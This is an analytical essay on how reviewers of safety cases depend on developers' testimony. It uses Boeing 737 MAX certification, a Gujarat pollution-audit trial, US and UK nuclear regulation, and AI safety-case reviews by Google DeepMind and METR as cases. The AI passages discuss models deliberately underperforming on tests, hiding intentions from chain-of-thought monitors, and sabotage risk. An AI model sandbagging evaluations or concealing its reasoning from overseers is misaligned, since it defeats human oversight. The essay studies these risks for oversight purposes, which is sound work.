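Without the company's definition of severe harm, the reviewers had to use their own threshold, which weakened their best counterexample. They were challenging the premise that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and they cited the CrowdStrike outage, which was severe by their threshold. But in a separate paper, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and declined to set a threshold. The company could therefore reply that a costly computer outage doesn't qualify. The reviewers couldn't rule out that reply because only the company could say what it had meant. The missing definition left the premise vague and therefore harder to refute.

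The reviewers still found plenty to examine in the published paper. The company had labelled its evidence for the premise about human employees "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertions. They also read the sources the company cited for the claim that a model needs some awareness of its situation to cause severe harm, and found that one of them also discussed failures that need no such awareness.

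The reviewers then looked at whether the tests were separate pieces of evidence. Nine of the company's eleven tests of situational awareness essentially checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Such repetition can weaken evidence as much as hidden failures do. If the ten tests in the earlier example were so alike that a system would pass or fail them all, ten passes would favour a sound system by only about 1.4 to 1, the same as a single pass. Outsiders could discover the repetition because Google DeepMind had published its tests, a decision the reviewers commended.

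The reviewers rated the evidence on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that the model did not reliably match the most skilled humans at stealth on the company's tasks, and that it did not reliably show the kinds of situational awareness the tests measured. They found only weak confirmation that the model would lack these abilities in actual use. One reason was that the tests were narrow, and a model with these abilities could still fail them for other reasons, such as poor planning or clumsy use of tools. Another was that the company tested a language model, but its staff would use a larger system, which the reviewers couldn't see. In a counter-case, the reviewers separately objected that the company had not ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model, though it had acknowledged the possibility.

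The review therefore shows that the published document did not justify its conclusion, but not that the company had no justification. The reviewers wrote that if a hazard analysis existed, they did not have access to it, which is the uncertainty in Dye's model. They wrote their own, though the company could have told them in a single email whether it already had one. They advised developers that cannot publish some evidence to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

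### "You haven't shown it"

A reviewer who lacks information can always reply that the company hasn't proved its claim, since the burden of proof is on the company. Clara doesn't need to know about the power failures to say that a summary isn't enough. On this view, missing information is the company's problem, not the reviewer's.

Much of this is right. Google DeepMind's reviewers knew that safety cases in other industries usually come with a record of hazards, so they could object when one was missing without knowing what it would have contained. A regulator could write down such expectations in advance. If every applicant had to submit its complete test log, including discarded runs, Clara would have seen the five power failures without having to think of them. A reviewer who consistently refuses incomplete cases would also give companies a reason to disclose more, as Milgrom's regulator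 does.

But selected evidence can look sufficient. A reviewer says "not shown" when she sees a gap, and she sees none in ten passes from ten reported tests. Asking for more evidence of the same kind doesn't help. If she raises the requirement from ten passes to a hundred, a company that hides its failures can still give her a hundred genuine passes, after about 143 tests on average for a deficient system and about 105 for a sound one.

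A reviewer who doesn't know which tests a company ran can request the complete record, which is better than asking about particular tests. But if the company sends her ten test reports, she can't tell from the reports alone whether it ran ten tests or fourteen. She can look for gaps in the numbering or compare the reports with computing records, if she can get them. Otherwise she has to take the company's word that the record is complete.

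A reviewer can never be certain that nothing is missing from a safety case. If she refused every case until she was certain, she would approve no deficient systems, but she would also reject every sound one, and her rejections wouldn't help anyone tell the two apart. At some point she has to decide that the evidence is enough, and a fact she has never heard of can't affect that decision.

A reviewer also needs competence to decide which gaps justify a refusal. Every safety case leaves something out, and companies usually have an explanation, such as that the log runs to thousands of pages or that the missing test concerns a component the plant won't use. Ben had the whole log but didn't notice the missing comparison with the plant's faults, so it would not have occurred to him to refuse approval over it.

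Refusal takes freedom too. David had all the information he needed to say "not shown", but he couldn't afford to say it.

A reviewer may be free to reject a safety case and still have little influence on what the company does. In April 2026, almost a year after Google DeepMind published its safety case, its reviewers in effect told the company that it hadn't shown its claim, but they had no power to stop it using the model. Grossman's seller discloses the number of apples because buyers will otherwise pay less. A company that can go ahead whatever the reviewer says is harmed much less by her scepticism, so it has much less reason to tell her anything.

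## Relying on the developer's word

A reviewer often has no way to check a company's answer to her question. Suppose Clara asks the manufacturer of the shutdown system whether its engineers discarded any test runs, and it replies, "No, we ran the tests properly." If she had the test log, she could look for gaps in the numbering, repeat a few runs and compare its dates with the engineers' timesheets. With only the reply, she has to decide whether to believe it.

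The log is evidence the reviewer can check, while the developer's reply is testimony, a claim the developer asks her to accept on their word. The distinction isn't sharp, because a person wrote the log and could have left runs out. But a log contains hundreds of details that have to fit with one another and with other records, so a false log is harder to write and easier to detect than a false statement in a reply.

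### Epistemic dependence

Epistemic dependence means having to accept a claim on another's word because one cannot check the grounds for it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) wrote that he believed smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, though he had no evidence of his own for either. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational. If A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to believe that A has them, then B can rationally believe it too.

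Hardwig thought B's reasons for believing A were odd because they show that A knows the subject but don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. A chain of people who trust one another must therefore end with someone who has the evidence. If nobody at the manufacturer ever compared the faults in the test with those in the plant, it doesn't help that the inspector trusts the safety manager and the safety manager trusts the engineers.

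Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig described a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Its measurement was based on 47 events the team found among more than two million pictures. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number.

Hardwig concluded that a layperson should usually defer to experts, but may refuse if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He thought bias matters less among experts, because they can test each other's arguments and will detect it. This reasoning doesn't carry over to safety review. Hardwig's layperson depends on the expert mainly for lack of training, whereas a regulator's engineer may be as well trained as the manufacturer's engineers and still depend on them, because the manufacturer holds the records she would need to detect their bias.

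### Whether testimony needs independent support

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs a reason to believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately be based on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless she has an undefeated reason to think it false or unlikely.

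If a stranger in a foreign city tells a tourist that her hotel is three blocks away, she seems justified in believing him though she knows almost nothing about him, which counts against the reductionists. The non-reductionists have to explain why it seems gullible to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, even with no particular reason for doubt. Some philosophers therefore defend hybrid views, for example that adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told and small children don't.

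The dispute matters less for safety review than it might seem, because even on the non-reductionist view, a hearer's right to believe a speaker is only a presumption. The hearer can lose it by learning something about the speaker. In an example from Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the passing traffic. He may be entitled to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

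A developer's commercial interest is a weaker reason to doubt its word than a blindfold is to doubt a witness's, since plenty of manufacturers with something to sell tell the truth. But a regulator who believes a false assurance puts other people's lives at risk, while a tourist who gets bad directions loses ten minutes. Even if the tourist can simply presume that a stranger is honest, the regulator should want positive reasons to believe the developer.

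### Questions to ask about a speaker

The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno described a standard argument from someone in a position to know, which Botting (2018) examines in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*. A source is in a position to know about a subject and asserts something about it, so the assertion is probably true. They attached three critical questions to it:

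1. Is the source in a position to know whether the claim is true?
2. Is the source honest, trustworthy and reliable?
3. Did the source actually assert the claim?

Botting considers the question about trustworthiness the significant one, because the other two only ask whether the argument's premises are true. In a safety review, though, the other two can be just as revealing. The person who tells Clara that the tests were fine may be a sales manager who has never been in the laboratory, and a developer who says "we are not aware of any discarded runs" has not said that there were none.

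Botting also argues that testimony should preserve doubt, meaning that it cannot justify more confidence in the hearer than the speaker expressed. A regulator who hears "we expect the pilot to notice within a few seconds" and writes down "the pilot will notice" has recorded more confidence than the developer expressed.

Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, and he listed five kinds of evidence that might help. A reviewer usually faces one company, but she can use most of these kinds of evidence to assess it.

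| Goldman's evidence | What a safety reviewer could look at |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | How well the company answers objections |
| Agreement among experts | Whether other people with knowledge of the system say the same |
| Assessments by third parties | Qualifications, accreditation, reports from other regulators |
| Interests and biases | What the speaker gains if the reviewer believes the claim |
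| Track record | Whether the company's earlier claims turned out to be true |

Agreement helps only if the people who agree are somewhat independent of one another. Suppose an engineer would vouch for a test with probability 0.9 if the team had run it properly and 0.3 if it hadn't. Her word then triples the odds that the team ran it properly. A second, equally reliable engineer who inspected the test rig himself would triple the odds again, but his word adds nothing if he signs whatever she signs, so ten signatures on a safety case may be little better evidence than one.

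Goldman's evidence on interests is a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, so bias need not explain the whole gap, but a reader who knew the sponsor would have had good reason to read more carefully.

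Goldman thought track records might be the best guide to which experts to trust. A claim that only experts can judge today may become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An AI developer could build a track record by publishing its predictions of what a model can do before anyone tests the model. Assurances about rare disasters are harder to check, because most false ones are never followed by an accident that would reveal the error.

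### The dependence argument

These ideas support an argument about what a regulator's acceptance is worth:

1. The proponent alone knows some of the facts that bear on safety.
2. The regulator must therefore take the proponent's word for them.
3. The proponent has an interest in the regulator's accepting the safety case.
4. So the regulator's acceptance is only as good as its reasons to trust the proponent.

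The first premise is true of almost any complex product, but it covers different kinds of facts. Some are in records that the company could hand over, such as a test log. Some are matters of skill that no file contains, such as an engineer's sense of which part of a design is fragile. Others are negative, for example that nobody tuned the system to do well on the test. The premise also assumes, too generously, that the company knows these facts. In a large company, one team may know something that the people who answer the regulator have never heard.

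The second premise is too strong when applied to anything that is recorded. A regulator with the power to demand the log needn't take the company's word for its contents, and a regulator with a laboratory can run some tests itself. Both still rely on the company's word that the log is complete. Checking therefore reduces what a regulator must take on trust but doesn't eliminate it, and the size of the reduction depends on the regulator's powers, staff and time.

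People who defend self-regulation usually dispute the third premise, arguing that a manufacturer has as much interest in safety as its regulator does, since accidents ruin its business. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, a study of American aircraft certification, Downer (2009) found that successive official investigations had used this argument to dismiss worries about conflicts of interest. The argument has some force in aviation. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s damaged the DC-10's reputation, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, few bought its successor, and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing.

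Downer was only partly persuaded. Manufacturers also face competitors and deadlines, and engineers are not impartial judges of systems they helped to build. If self-interest were enough to ensure safety, certification would have no purpose. Manufacturers may also want a safe product without wanting to tell a regulator about every doubt. A manager who believes that an aircraft is safe may see a regulator's question as a pointless delay and give the answer that ends the conversation soonest.

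A regulator can be more confident that a system is safe than that the company's assurances are true, because it can check part of the safety case itself and the system may be safe even if the assurances are false. Suppose a regulator is 80% sure that the assurances are true. If it would be 99% sure that the system is safe when they are true and 50% sure when they are false, it should be about 89% sure overall. Further work on the parts it can check cannot raise that figure above 90% unless the regulator also learns more about whether the assurances are true or how safe the system would be if they were false.

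### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

Downer argues that the FAA copes with this problem by assessing the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft themselves, which he calls second-order regulation.

His example of why the agency can't check everything is the test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. The birds should hit the engine at its most vulnerable point, but where that is depends on their speed and weight and on how the fan blades bend and crack. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots and maintained that a higher speed would make the test less severe. The pilots' union doubted this. Settling the question takes materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists, and it is only one detail of a single test on one part of the aircraft.

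The FAA relies on designees, who are manufacturers' employees acting on its behalf and usually have 15 to 20 years' experience. It had about three designees for each member of its certification staff in 1980 and 11 in 1992. Government auditors concluded in 1993 that designees did 90% to 95% of the regulatory work. For the Boeing 747-400's flight management computer, the FAA delegated practically everything because its own staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements.

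The FAA kept the ability to judge the designees. Its staff dealt with them constantly and heard which engineers were careful, which teams were struggling and who had doubts about a design. Downer compares this knowledge to interactional expertise. He quotes a former aviation engineer who thought the FAA trusted designees because there was "no better alternative".

This is a reasonable way to handle know-how, which the FAA could not acquire by demanding documents. It is also close to what Hardwig recommends, since the agency looks for good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons. But a good opinion of an engineer only helps the regulator decide whether to believe what she says, so it is no help if she says nothing. The method also works less well for a new function that nobody has flown than for familiar technology, where reputations rest on years of results. Downer thought that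 it also had a political drawback, because the FAA let the public believe that it was inspecting machines.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like earlier versions. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

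A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, MCAS pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on one sensor as a safety issue, along with the way MCAS reset itself and repeated the command.

The FAA's relationship with designees had changed since the period Downer described. Since 2009, Boeing had held an organisation designation authorisation, under which the company itself selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. Second-order regulation depends on the regulator knowing the people it trusts, and this arrangement put Boeing's managers between the FAA and those employees.

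Boeing also changed MCAS during development. It first designed the system for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and raised the most it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA asked a panel of 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, asked in the covering letter to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), whether poor communication was partly why nobody had dealt with the consequences of turning "a relatively benign system" into a much more aggressive one.

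The panel concluded that the FAA could not properly assess the certification work Boeing proposed for MCAS because the agency knew too little about the system and had limited involvement (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who acted for the agency (Insurance Journal, 2019). Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately, the panel found (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019).

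The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. The committee also found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it a new function might require more certification work and pilot training.

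In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decided what training pilots would need. The two pilots had concealed that MCAS now worked at low speeds. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA staff responsible for airworthiness, but the training group, which most needed the information, didn't have it.

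The MAX does not show that delegation always fails. Hart noted in his letter that the same certification process had helped to keep fatal airliner crashes to an average of one for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. If the FAA had done all the work itself with too few specialists, it might have missed the problem too. The step that second-order regulation relies on failed. Through its designees, the agency had access to people who knew about the ten-second test, but they did not tell it.

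In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and barred managers from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS could. The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about how pilots will behave.

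In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised its designees in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs. The FAA has also changed a separate delegation, which lets Boeing issue the final certificate for each aircraft that leaves the factory. It took this work back for the MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 Boeing and the agency began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The law has made designees more answerable to the FAA, but the FAA still depends on them.

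### Making testimony easier to check

A regulator that has to rely on testimony can still ask for testimony that is easier to check. Instead of accepting "we ran the tests properly", it might ask for a written statement that the manufacturer ran 14 tests between 3 and 14 March, discarded four because a named engineer thought the rig was faulty, and did not check the rig after any pass. If any of these details were false, a technician who was there could contradict it. Writing the statement also pushes the manufacturer to find out what happened, because an official who would readily repeat that the tests went well may ask the laboratory before signing a statement that gives the number of tests.

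Companies often limit a statement to what they know. "We know of no discarded runs" can be true even if runs were discarded, because the person who signs may never have asked. A better statement would specify whom the company asked and which records it searched.

Penalties make signed statements more informative by discouraging false ones. Suppose that 20 of every 100 manufacturers have hidden failed tests, and that the other 80 all sign a statement that they have hidden none. If 16 of the 20 also sign, about 17% of the signed statements are false. If the risk of prosecution leaves only four of them willing to sign, the figure falls to about 5%.

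In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and some regulators can fine companies that mislead them. The MAX case shows how hard it can be to hold an individual responsible. Boeing accepted a criminal penalty of $243.6 million for the deception, but in 2022 a jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors had charged. Penalties can reduce sincere mistakes only by encouraging people to check before they sign.

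Sampling lets a reviewer test a large set of statements by examining a few. Suppose a company supplies a summary of 1,000 test runs and has misreported 5% of them. If the reviewer picks 50 at random and checks each against its original recording, she has about a 92% chance of finding at least one misreported run. She must choose the runs herself, and the method can't reveal runs that the company left out of the summary.

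Interviews can reveal facts that nobody wrote down. If one in ten of the relevant employees knows that a statement is wrong and would say so, one interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 10% chance of revealing the error, and ten have about a 65% chance. The reviewer should ask about specifics and compare the answers rather than rely on her impression of who seems honest. Some psychologists have found that people are poor at detecting false testimony, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing objections to reductionism.

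### METR's assurance checklist

METR used several of these methods when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm or deny, each with a brief explanation. METR chose assumptions that it expected its own assessment to depend on.

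The checklist has ten main items. Several concern hidden abilities. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability, that the model had no surprising features METR hadn't heard about, and that nobody had seen it deliberately underperform in tests at any point in training. Others concern METR's access, such as whether it was seeing the model's raw reasoning or a summary. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential to the assessment.

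The most detailed item concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers and reviewers read it for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. METR therefore asked whether Anthropic had directly trained the model's reasoning to look acceptable.

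Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that reviewers can catch honest errors by asking specific questions. If a reviewer had only asked whether the chain of thought was reliable, Anthropic would probably have said yes and believed it.

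Other answers were harder to test. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models, which mattered to the argument that the new model was not dramatically more capable. To check for misrepresentation, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted a request for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately, but it had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak evidence.

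METR published its questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. Anthropic also checked the review for confidential information before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes. Readers are therefore at the end of one of Hardwig's chains, since they have to trust METR's judgement of answers that METR partly had to trust. METR asked Anthropic to make the answers available to Anthropic's employees. This is an easy and sensible check, because they are the people most likely to notice a false answer, but it works only if they feel free to object.

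METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. But in its comments on the review, it acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many claims and that its current practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process. Anthropic looked into the question about the chain of thought and reported a correction that weakened its own case, but a company that wanted to deceive METR could have repeated the word "negligible" instead.

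## Economic and political pressure on reviewers

A reviewer who doubts that something is "negligible" can ask again, as METR did. Whether she does depends partly on the consequences for her. David knew the shutdown system would miss three in ten faults, but he signed anyway because most of his income came from its manufacturer.

Reviewers are under pressure when they have something to lose by asking a question or reaching an unwelcome conclusion, even if nobody intends it. The manufacturer may never have thought of dropping David, but if David believes it would drop him, he has a reason to keep quiet.

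A manufacturer can change a reviewer's report through evidence or economic pressure. If it gives the reviewer records showing that most of the plant's power failures are too short to matter, he may change his mind, and he should if the records are good. If it instead mentions that his contract is up for renewal, he may change his report just as quickly without learning anything about the system.

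A lawful instruction to weigh costs can be hard to tell apart from pressure. British law requires nuclear operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so an inspector has to accept some risks that would be far too expensive to remove. This isn't pressure, because Parliament has set the question and she loses nothing whichever way she answers it. It would be pressure if her managers let her know that inspectors who refuse permits don't get promoted. A useful test is whether she would be worse off for refusing a permit than for granting it, or for asking questions than for staying silent.

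Pressure can also push a reviewer towards refusal. An official who approves a reactor that later fails may lose her career, while one who delays a sound reactor for five years will probably keep hers. People who want faster reviews often make this argument, with some justification. But adding pressure to approve doesn't restore her judgement, because she is still responding to something other than the evidence.

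Pressure to approve makes a reviewer's approvals less informative and her rejections more informative. Suppose again that 20 out of every 100 systems have a serious hidden flaw. A reviewer who depends on the manufacturer accepts all 80 sound systems and 18 of the flawed ones, rejecting only the worst two. An accepted system still has about an 18% chance of a serious flaw, while a rejected one certainly has one.

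### Five sources of pressure

Several people can put a reviewer under pressure, and they have different things to take away from her.

| Who has the power | What the reviewer may lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever pays | Fees and future work | A factory that hires its own pollution auditor |
| Whoever can end access | This review, or the next one | An AI developer that can withdraw from an assessment |
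| Whoever sets the deadline | The time or money to ask more questions | A government that limits how long a licence review can take |
| Whoever controls budgets and appointments | Staff, funds or another term | A minister who decides a regulator's funding |
| Whoever can dismiss | A job | A president who removes a commissioner, or a company that fires an employee |

One body may hold several of these powers. An AI developer that hires an evaluator usually pays her, controls her access and sets her deadline, so changing only one of these arrangements may not help her much.

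Industry funding doesn't always put pressure on reviewers. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gets most of its money from the companies it regulates, but they have to pay whatever it concludes, and they can't choose another regulator. A manufacturer that hires its own reviewer can put more pressure on them, because it can hire someone else if it dislikes their conclusions.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

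The strongest evidence that a payer's power changes what reviewers report comes from a randomised trial in the western Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got work and were paid.

Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the regulator. On paper, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

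Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random selection put 233 of them under a new system for two years, while 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

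1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report concluded.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

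Late in the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of audits at these plants falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because readings far below it were more likely to attract the regulator's attention.

Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to file such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm with itself. The same firms reported more truthfully when clients couldn't choose their auditor, so the new system didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

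About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution on average than the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from accurate reports because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor paid the higher fee could still have saved about 26,000 rupees in travel and laboratory costs by inventing the readings, so higher pay alone gave her little reason to do the work. With repeat checks alone, she would still have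 wanted a reputation for leniency, because it wins clients when plants hire their own auditors.

Pooled payment and assigned reviewers carry over to safety cases more easily than repeat checks, because they don't depend on what is being reviewed. Repeat checks need something that can be measured again, like the chimney the engineers tested. Two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a safety case is adequate, and paying them to agree would encourage each to guess what the other will say. But a safety case also contains many things that a second reviewer can recheck, such as the result of a test or the number of runs in a log, and a regulator could reward accuracy on those.

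The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator's power to punish plants, which outside reviewers of frontier AI don't have over developers.

### Deadlines and dismissals at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A public regulator doesn't have David's problem, because no manufacturer chooses it. But it depends on the politicians who fund it and appoint its leaders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has faced several kinds of political pressure since May 2025.

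On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules. The order gave the NRC 18 months to finish and asked it to balance safety concerns against the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security, according to the White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The new rules had to set an 18-month limit for deciding whether a company may build and operate a new reactor. According to the State of Oklahoma's summary of the order, the limit for deciding whether an existing reactor may keep running was one year, and Trump told the agency to cut staff. But he allowed some teams to grow, including those that license new reactors.

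Reformers argue that review had become slow and out of proportion to the risk. Trump pointed out in the order that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete. The NRC had authorised far fewer since, and only two of those had entered commercial operation. This comparison is weak evidence about regulation, because after the 1970s demand for electricity grew more slowly, interest rates rose, and many projects ran far over budget. Trump's complaint about fees is stronger. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so it can recover the cost of an unnecessary question from the company that has to answer it, and nobody at the agency bears the cost of the delay.

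Critics, including the physicist Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the order would compromise the NRC's independence and make a serious accident more likely. Such an accident would also badly damage the industry.

The parts of the order differ in how much pressure they put on reviewers. One part asks the NRC to balance safety against other benefits. Congress had already asked for something similar in 2024, when it told the agency to revise its mission so that regulation doesn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power. People can reasonably object to the balance, or to a president setting it for an agency that Congress made independent, but an engineer who applies it loses nothing by finding a reactor unsafe.

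The deadlines are different because Trump ordered the NRC to enforce them with fixed caps on the hourly fees it can recover. If a cap pays for 20,000 hours, and the staff have used them all when an engineer notices a gap in the analysis of the cooling system, the agency would have to pay for another 500 hours of questions from its own budget. Asking questions cost the agency too little under the old system, but a cap can make it cost too much at the end of a review, when the staff know enough to ask the best questions.

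Reviewers can meet a deadline by refusing an application. If the applicant has the burden of proof, the NRC can refuse a licence on the last day because important questions remain open. The deadline favours approval only if refusing would harm the reviewers more than approving, which depends on who can punish them.

In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner with about four years of his term left. The law that created the commission allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said that Trump had removed him without cause and contrary to law. A White House spokeswoman defended the decision, saying that organisations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals.

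The Supreme Court later sided with the president in a similar dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that Congress could not stop the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected them. The case did not concern the NRC, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenting justices named the NRC among the agencies whose heads the president could now remove at will. In a separate case, the Court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception.

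A reasonable argument for letting a president dismiss commissioners is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, so a president who answers for nuclear safety should be able to replace officials who do the job badly. The same power would let a president dismiss officials who are too close to industry, as some at the Minerals Management Service were before the Macondo blowout. But a commissioner who wants to refuse a licence now knows that the president, who can dismiss her, has publicly asked for faster approvals. This may discourage some commissioners from refusing, though others would still do so.

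ExchangeMonitor's *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months* (2025) reported that Trump told the agency to work on its restructuring with the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body. The NRC said it would comply. An NRC engineer who expects job cuts may worry about which colleagues will look slow.

Researchers could compare the questions that NRC staff raised before and after the order, see which kinds disappeared, and ask engineers outside the agency whether the answers used to matter. This would help show whether the NRC dropped unnecessary questions, as reformers expect, or necessary ones, as critics expect. Licensing speed would be less informative because both sides predict that it will increase. The comparison could be done within a few years, long before accident statistics showed anything.

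### Nuclear reform in Britain

British ministers have also asked for quicker and more proportionate nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government set up in 2025 under the economist John Fingleton, concluded that the system had become too complex and too risk-averse, and had helped make Britain one of the most expensive places in the world to build a nuclear plant.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR Strategy*, published in July 2026, sets out the regulator's new vision of itself as "a modern, agile and productive regulator enabling innovation and growth". ONR promises to be clear about what is "good enough" and to stop asking for improvements once an operator has met the requirements. It also plans to help carry out the Taskforce's recommendations and to redesign its charges to make companies' costs more predictable.

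Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes a related set of nine principles that the government, regulators and industry wrote together. Under these principles, the effort to show compliance should be proportionate to the risk. They also include a warning that cautious assumptions can accumulate in analyses of extremely unlikely events.

An analyst might estimate the effect of an accident using five pessimistic assumptions, each with only a one in ten chance of being true. If the five are independent, the chance that they are all true is one in 100,000. An operator could spend a lot of money protecting a plant against a combination of circumstances that will almost certainly never occur, during an accident that is itself very unlikely. This is a good reason to ask reviewers to assess the whole analysis as well as each assumption.

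The assumptions in a safety case may not be independent. A single flood can disable the pumps, block the road and keep the relief crew at home. A reviewer therefore needs time to find out whether the assumptions are connected, and a regulator under pressure to be quick may not give her that time.

Much of the criticism in Britain has come from conservation groups such as the Wildlife Trusts, which objected mainly to the Taskforce's proposals on habitat protection. The worry about the safety changes is instead that a regulator whose vision includes growth will gradually come to treat a refusal as a failure.

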